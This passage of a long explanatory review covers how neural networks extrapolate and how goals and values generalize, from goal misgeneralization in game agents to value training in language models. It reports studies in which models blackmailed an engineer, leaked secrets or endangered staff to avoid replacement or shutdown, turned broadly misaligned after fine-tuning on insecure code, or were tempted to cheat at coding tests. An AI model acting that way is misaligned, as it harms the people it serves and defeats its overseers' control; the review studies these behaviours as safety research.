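TabPFN has a different prior and, according to Aguilar and colleagues, does not extrapolate beyond the inputs it has been given. Adding sine and cosine columns removed the need to extrapolate, but using logarithms did not. When the target was x² and TabPFN received the logarithms of both x and the answers, its predictions stayed within the range of the answers it had seen. Its error was 85.4 percent, compared with 28.3 percent for TimesFM given the same information. Large, pretrained networks therefore extrapolate differently by default, depending on their training data and how the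 problem is presented.

### Do language models expect the same functions as people?

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the priors of models trained on text. They used Gaussian processes to generate random functions. A setting called the kernel determines whether the functions are smooth or jagged. For each of four kernels, they generated 200 functions of one to four variables and gave the models up to 49 noisy examples of each function in a prompt. They mainly used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

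With more examples, the models' errors approached those of a statistical method that was given the kernel used to generate the function, and were far below those from copying the nearest example. The two larger versions performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. But the new inputs came from the same range as the examples, so these results show how the models predict values between known points, not how they continue a curve beyond them.

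Akata and colleagues identified the models' expectations by calculating how probable each prediction would be under different kernels. For functions of one variable, the predictions were most probable under the kernel for jagged curves, even when the true function was smooth. Earlier psychological studies cited in the paper found that people tend to expect smooth, predictable functions. With three or four variables, however, the smoothest kernel described the models' predictions best.

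Part of the apparent preference for jagged functions comes from how it was measured. A jagged curve is harder to predict, so its kernel spreads probability over a wider range and penalizes errors less. Suppose two kernels predict the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. A model's prediction that misses this mean by 0.3 is about 18 times as probable under the second kernel, whichever kind of function the model is biased toward. Akata and colleagues found that even predictions from a method designed for smooth functions scored better under the jagged kernel.

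After they corrected for this, smoother kernels fitted some of the models' predictions better. The predictions still seemed to favor functions that change over short distances, so a weaker form of the bias remained. This differs from the spectral bias of networks trained on curves by gradient descent, which fit slow waves first. A bias in how a network trains need not reappear in how the trained network makes predictions on a new problem. Akata and colleagues suggest that the cause could be either the transformer's attention mechanism or its training text.

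Akata and colleagues further trained the smallest Qwen model on smooth functions, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards predictions close to the right answers. Both methods brought the model's predictions closer to what the smooth kernel implies and reduced its errors on new smooth functions.

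The two methods differed on jagged functions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's predictions for them tended to fit worse than before, as if the training had biased it toward smoothness everywhere. Reinforcement learning improved the fit for both smooth and jagged functions. This is limited evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better, since it comes from one small model and relies on the same imperfect measure. But it does show that a modest amount of further training can shift a pretrained prior, even in cases where the shift does harm.

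### What this predicts about goals

If learned goals generalize in the same way, an agent far from its training data may fall back on whatever worked best on average, rather than pursue the intended goal or the proxy. For example, an agent might be trained in mazes where the red door is on the right 70 percent of the time. In a maze with unfamiliar walls and lighting, what it sees would influence its actions less, and it would increasingly turn right wherever the door was. This would look more like a breakdown than the pursuit of a wrong goal. But if the unfamiliar maze contained something extremely red, the agent might head for it more strongly than ever, just as speckled noise made faces seem older.

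A pretrained system can also fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose developers fine-tune a language model to be honest with customers, and someone later uses it to negotiate between companies. It may give a stock response from its fine-tuning, such as a refusal, or it may imitate the negotiators in its pretraining texts, including dishonest ones. The second outcome would resemble TimesFM's wave, where the model skilfully continued a familiar pattern that the recent examples did not justify. In that case, the effects of value training should weaken as situations become less like the fine-tuning examples.

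If this is right, changing the pretraining data should change behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even if two systems behave identically on the fine-tuning examples. Changing how a system is trained to respond to a few unfamiliar cases should affect its default more than adding many familiar cases to the training data. Presenting the same situation in a different format may bring out a different pattern from pretraining. The comparison would fail if systems competently and consistently kept pursuing a goal they had learned only in fine-tuning, in situations where both their defaults and the patterns from pretraining would lead them to do something else.

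## Which goals agents trained by reward pursue in new environments

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges monsters and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which always lay at the far right next to a wall. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, these levels were ambiguous between two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end.

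An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. To allow for this, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with a program that moved or jumped to the right at random. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent got it 59.13 percent of the time and the program got it 55.50 percent of the time. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters could account for the entire difference. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost as much reward with the coin invisible as with it visible.

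The training method produces two connected networks, and "go right" describes what only one of them learned. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

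### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Agents learned to go for the coin much more often when Langosco and colleagues moved it in just 2 percent of training levels, and moving it in more levels helped further. Davis used this result against counting arguments. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. This resembles Xu and colleagues' condition for straight-line targets, where the training examples have to cover every direction but need not extend far.

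Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese, required more variety in training. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. As the region grew, the agent found cheese elsewhere more often, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

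Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of these networks, which had trained with cheese in a five-by-five region. In about 5,000 test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network went to the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, and it was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close. So "go to the corner" is too simple a description of what this network pursued.

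Mini and colleagues also found eleven groups of units halfway through the network that responded to the cheese's position. Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze. The network could represent where the cheese was and use that to steer the mouse, even though the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

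These agents show goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, because they have the abilities the intended goal requires but behave in line with a different goal.

Shah and colleagues' most striking example came from an environment that wasn't designed to produce it. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, gaining reward for correct visits and losing it for wrong ones. During training, an expert partner often showed the way, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles, kept incurring penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had enough information to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the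 map, which was a breakdown rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Some agents learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn no reward. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, and when they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them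 all before opening the last chests.

An agent can also leave its training range by getting better at its task. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered. This is a real example of an agent choosing its own inputs, like the agent that picked ever larger values of x.

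### A preference that depended on the colour channel

The definition doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments on functions suggest that the agent will learn whichever goal the network can represent more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, matching the colour rather than the shape, as one would expect if colour is easier to detect.

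To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version. The network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so a network can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before, but many preferred the line when it was green. These agents had probably learned to find the goal through the green grid rather than by its shape.

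The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the mazes they trained in. On a plain black background, about as many agents favoured a red line as favoured a green one, and many had no strong preference. This preference between the lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The background also affected their behaviour, though it had nothing to do with the reward. With textured backgrounds, agents treated red and green lines quite differently, but with black ones they treated them almost the same.

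Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some agents in another set of 512, all trained to reach a white line, behaved unlike any of the others. For example, only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained and tested a single agent could easily miss a result this rare, or mistake it for typical behaviour.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

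Brown and Young studied many combinations of goals instead of repeating one. Their agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. A goal was a black, red or blue object in the shape of a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red and black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing, for a total of 298 agents.

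For the tests, Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had mostly involved one object at a time, so it didn't determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar ones. An agent might, for example, have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to green circles, and green circles to red crosses.

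To test for such inconsistency, they gave each object a single score per agent, using the Elo system from chess. If objects A and B have scores V₁ and V₂, the predicted probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V₁ − V₂)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance. No set of scores can reproduce a circular preference. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly coherent, even between objects that they had never met in training.

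The scores also showed that the agents had usually learned to pursue shape more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black. An agent that trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses of any colour, but one that trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects.

Agents kept pursuing goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, which limited how much it learned to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The order of training could therefore matter a great deal when the goals shared a feature,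 but it made little difference otherwise.

Old goals may persist because early training damages an agent's ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how agents can overfit their first experiences so badly that they learn poorly from later ones. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have since turned to more measurable causes of poor learning, such as units that stop responding. But old goals could also persist without such damage, because a maze that contains only a red cross gives the agent no reason to stop valuing blue diamonds.

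### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also propose a method, called latent policy gradients, for predicting an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0. The object's value to the agent is

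v = φ · Sw

where S, the saliency matrix, is a table of numbers that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the agent reaches each with probability proportional to that object's eᵛ, and reaches neither with probability proportional to 1.

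To simulate a training stage, the method changes w in 100 small steps of gradient ascent, each in the direction that most increases the objective

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is higher when the agent reaches its goal more often. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets the strength of this effect. The slope of J is proportional to 1 − τv, so the value of the goal, v, rises until it reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, v reaches 1.43, which gives a success rate of 81 percent. A second stage starts from the w that the first produced.

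In a maze without distractors, every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, which depends on the goal's features. If a stage runs to the end, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

Each stage adds only the value the goal still lacks and divides it among the goal's features according to their salience. The fitted saliences were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If we start from zero and ignore the smaller effects between features, the formula gives the following values.

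| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.48 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Cross | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already values red at 0.81, so the value of a red cross needs to rise by only 0.63 to reach 1.43. Part of that increase goes to red and the remaining 0.41 goes to crosses, which is less than half of what crosses get without the earlier training. Diamonds keep their value because the second stage never involves them. The same arithmetic explains why old goals persist, why new ones are weaker, and why the order of training matters.

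Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a starting value, 57 numbers in all, to make the simulated preferences match the observed ones as closely as possible. All agents shared the same 57 numbers. The table gives the mismatch, measured by KL divergence, on training histories not used in the fit, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Method | Random quarter of histories held out | Fitted on one-stage histories, tested on two-stage ones | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
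|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the hardest test, because the method had to predict the results of two-stage training using only one-stage agents. The mismatch was about half what it would be with equal probabilities. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, so order explains a small part of the agents' overall preferences, despite its large effect on some pairs of goals. On the full dataset, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear-cut cases. That fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object and compared only how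 often it reached each one.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If a few well-chosen levels can correct a goal, training should concentrate on them. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it gives rare levels little weight. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 percent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average, so its policy can count as nearly optimal.

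Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing regret instead, which is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn in a level and the reward the agent earns. An imagined opponent chooses the levels to make this regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy π with the smallest worst case:

min over π of [max over levels θ of (best reward in θ − reward of π in θ)]

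The opponent can now choose to present only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, which raises the corner-seeking mouse's regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Regret is zero in a maze that no mouse can solve, so an opponent seeking high regret has no reason to pick one. An opponent seeking low reward could pick such mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

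They tested this in three gridworlds, simple mazes made of squares. One had cheese usually in a corner, another had cheese usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. In each, they varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its proxy required different behaviour. Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy unless this share was at least about 10 percent in the corner and key mazes, or about 1 percent in the dish mazes. Training for much longer helped a little in the dish mazes.

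The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to these. In the corner mazes, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods went to the cheese when only 1 percent of levels had it outside the corner. ACCEL worked at every share above zero that was tested, down to 0.001 percent, if it was given the exact maximum reward possible on each level.

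Nobody knows the best possible reward, so the methods estimate it, for instance from the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. This estimate fails when the agent has never done well there. In the key mazes, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Researchers are still looking for better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The methods also need a way to reach the informative levels. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to the levels could move the cheese out of the corner.

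Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels, which is easy to ensure when the goal is cheese. But for Christiano's questions that no person can grade, the opponent could find the agent's mistakes only if someone could recognize them.

### How well the function experiments predicted these results

Ease of representation predicted the agents' goals well, provided that it is measured for the network in question. Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour. The images may explain part of the difference, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking them for Langosco and colleagues' network made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. A general claim that networks find colour simpler, or that they find shape simpler, would have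 been wrong in one of the two cases. Brown and Young avoided this problem by measuring salience on some agents and using it to predict the behaviour of others, which is the kind of advance test the simplicity view needs.

The results on random seeds support a compromise between the simplicity view and the view that training leaves the goal undetermined. In CoinRun, going right is much easier to learn than finding a coin, and agents pursued this proxy in run after run. When the red and green grids worked equally well, the outcome depended on the random seed.

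Training coverage mattered as much for agents as for curves, and a few informative levels usually had a large effect. In the earlier calculation with red and blue doors, rare counterexamples eventually corrected the goal, but very slowly. Slow correction could explain why some agents kept pursuing a proxy when counterexamples made up less than 1 or 10 percent of their training, but the experiments don't establish this.

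Fitting a single curve gave no reason to expect coherent preferences, because a network that has learned the sine function doesn't choose between options, and its errors outside the training range don't form a ranking. Coherence makes it more reasonable to describe an agent by its goals, because one score per object summarizes its choices in new mazes. But coherence doesn't require anything like a desire. An agent that adds up a value for each of an object's visible features and heads for the object with the highest total will be coherent automatically.

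The effects of training order are also absent when a network learns one function from one dataset. They more closely resemble the results on pretrained networks, where earlier training changed how a network extrapolated from new data. Latent policy gradients show that ordinary gradient steps can produce these effects, so the effects extend the comparison with function extrapolation and do not contradict it.

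All of this evidence comes from games and mazes with a few objects, and mostly from small networks that started with random parameters. Brown and Young used one type of network and one seed per agent, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can reverse a preference. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. The researchers also knew which features could matter, because they had drawn the objects. To apply the same method to an assistant that answers questions, researchers would need a list of the features it might have learned to value, such as accuracy, politeness or agreement with the user, and a way to measure how salient each is.

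## How values trained into language models extend to new situations

After pretraining on many kinds of text, a language model learns how an assistant should answer through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These later stages cover only a small part of what people will ask it. If values extend to new situations the way a pretrained network extends a curve beyond the points it was trained on, two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could still act differently in situations those examples don't cover, because pretraining gave them different priors.

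### One set of cheese preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested this directly. AI developers often write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss the spec.

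The simplest experiment by Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

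The first copy then preferred the more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed. The results held across four training seeds.

This result is like two curves that agree on an interval but differ outside it. TimesFM and the polynomial search also continued nearly the same data in different ways, but they were entirely different methods. Li and colleagues changed only the documents, so the documents must have caused the difference. In terms of Barnes's husky example, the documents raised the prior probability of one explanation Z, and the fine-tuning examples were then as consistent with Z as with any other explanation.

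A second experiment tested models in a situation less like the training data. A model runs a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations with no tools and no such temptation. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the share of tests in which two models took harmful actions.

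| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce, as a prior should. They let Li and colleagues reach similar results with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions even without the documents.

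Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third split them into many more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the reasons did more to stop Qwen2.5-32B from reinterpreting a rule to justify doing harm. The model did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent with the detailed rules, and 2 percent with the reasons.

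### Documents whose effect faded with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives a much less encouraging result. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or word fragments) describing AIs that behave well, and another on the same number describing AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, with no safety training, and tested them on situations increasingly unlike those in the documents.

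| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar situations | Best after documents about good AIs, worst after documents about bad AIs |
| Seven chat tests | Both kinds of document matched or beat no documents, usually by similar amounts |
| Tests of agents, including temptations to cheat at coding | No consistent difference |

The two kinds of document had different effects on only two of the chat tests. Documents about good AIs led to less blackmail, but documents about bad AIs led to better scores on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI has no good explanation for this. One suggestion is that both kinds of document made the topic of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model.

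The fading partly resembles the return to a default that Kang and colleagues observed in image classifiers. A classifier drifting towards the optimal constant solution stops responding to its input, whereas these models kept working through complicated tasks. They converged on behaviour that came from their shared pretraining and reasoning training, so if this is a default, it is a whole way of acting rather than a constant output.

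The later training may also have overwritten what the models learned from the documents. OpenAI found that the harm from the documents about bad AIs tended to disappear during reasoning training. However, the three models still ranked in the expected order on the most similar questions, so overwriting cannot explain everything.

The studies by OpenAI and by Li and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI trained its model on stories about fictional AIs, with no later training to act like the good ones. Li and colleagues used documents describing how the model itself should behave, then fine-tuned it on examples. In their email tests, too, the documents alone were far less effective than the documents and examples together. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may work better earlier in training.

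### Insecure code and misconduct everywhere

Both of those studies tried to make training generalize more broadly, but broad generalization has also happened by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This behavior, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

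*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons that ruled out the simplest explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the request said the code was for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was just as insecure, so the model must have learned something from the mismatch between what the user asked for and what the assistant delivered.

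Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applied the same procedure to eight open models with thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. It found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect fragile. A few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this quick recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned repeatedly.

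### Why the broad change is easier to learn

The model could have learned to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) searched for narrow solutions of this kind that fit the training data equally well and found no strong ones. This agrees with the title of another 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*.

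The calculation with red and blue doors suggests a reason. Suppose a model's tendency to cause harm is

h = 3g + n·C

where C is 1 for a coding request and 0 for anything else. The number g is the strength of a general harmful tendency that the model can already represent well, and n is the strength of a new habit confined to code. Every fine-tuning example is a coding request for which h should be 1. Gradient descent from zero raises g three times as fast as n and stops at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. On a question about cooking, h is then 0.9. The narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 1, fits the examples perfectly, but training never gets there.

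Also training on harmless answers to ordinary questions would eventually force g to zero. In practice, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that merely mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data did not prevent misalignment. This may be because the correction was too slow, as it was with rare blue doors. Penalising changes to the model's answers to those examples, measured by KL divergence, worked better.

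*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn the narrow task first and become broadly misaligned only later, which does not fit the calculation, where g and n grow together. The change may start early and take time to show. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a link to broad misalignment in the first step of fine-tuning. The network that learned clock arithmetic also developed its method long before its answers to new problems improved. If something similar happens here, developers who stop training early could keep the narrow skill and avoid most of the visible harm, but a test at that point could miss a change already under way.

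### A new rule or a familiar character

The calculation assumes that the model already has a harmful tendency to strengthen. Pretraining text contains many villains, con artists and malicious machines, and a model has to represent such characters to predict what they will say. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) summarizes a theory of this kind that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. In this theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning can then affect many unrelated answers by changing which character the model simulates.

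Researchers have found activity inside models that matches this description. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity that control character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or make up facts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar pattern for a toxic character, and strengthening it made a model misbehave in many tasks. Their colleague Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses patterns linked to a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

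*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the most direct test. Harmful training data from four unrelated domains involved the same small set of activity patterns, which existed before any fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the patterns to a model without the harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned. The second result is stronger evidence because the model had learned nothing new.

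If training selects a character, Bayes' rule explains why training on insecure code is harmless when the user requests it for a lesson. Suppose a conscientious character slips insecure code into 1 percent of answers, a malicious one slips it into half, and the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against the malicious one. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so after three examples they are about 12 to 1 in its favour. But both characters would supply insecure code for a lesson, so those examples leave the odds unchanged. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the same reasoning fits a remedy called inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that if the training prompts tell a model to misbehave, it is less likely to misbehave later without that instruction.

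A complete switch to a villain would presumably produce bad answers nearly every time, but GPT-4o produced them 6 or 20 percent of the time. The examples also fit other characters, such as a careless programmer, who might write insecure code just as often without wishing anyone harm. Such ambiguity may be one reason different fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence of stable patterns inside models that mark misalignment.

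Selecting a character is still a form of extrapolation. A character determines answers to many questions that fine-tuning never touched, just as TimesFM's choice of a wave fixed every later value. The small networks trained from scratch had no such stock of ready-made continuations. Someone who knew only those networks would have expected training on code to change answers about dictators unpredictably or not at all, rather than make them worse in a coherent way.

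### Training on the test and training on advice

If a model can take on harmful characters, it can also take on decent ones, and Anthropic has tried to strengthen those. In a test with a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalized badly, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act. On their account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In one version of the test,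 Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The obvious way to reduce these choices was to train the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
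|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with harmless actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference, even though the situations were very similar to the test. Examples that also gave reasons for the action worked far better. The most efficient training set consisted of advice, even though in it the user faces the dilemma and the model only responds.

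The advice worked because of its quality as well as its variety. Claude had revised each answer to match Anthropic's constitution for the model. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. They also found that putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved training answers reduced harmful actions further. This fits the calculation with two authors, because behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

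In an automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct, training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the results, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on such dilemmas therefore also removes a warning sign, because the model stops choosing blackmail while most of the misconduct remains.

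Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations the model had formed in pretraining. Training on many documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which Anthropic used environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The effect of OpenAI's documents had faded, but OpenAI followed them with training on mathematics and code. Later rewards may preserve the character that documents teach better if they favour that character than if they are unrelated to it.

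In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats. Although the tools were useless for the task, performance on the blackmail tests improved faster. Xu and colleagues' work on straight-line targets would suggest a similar result. Safety training had covered refusing harmful requests, but almost never with tools present, just as a set of animal photographs might lack camels on grass.

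In the dispute over whether values generalize as well as abilities, Soares objected that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. The advice experiment is some evidence that training can connect the two, since training the model to judge other people's choices changed its own behavior. The connection was incomplete, because even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, as if it had not fully taken on the character it could describe.

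### Rewards for good answers about health

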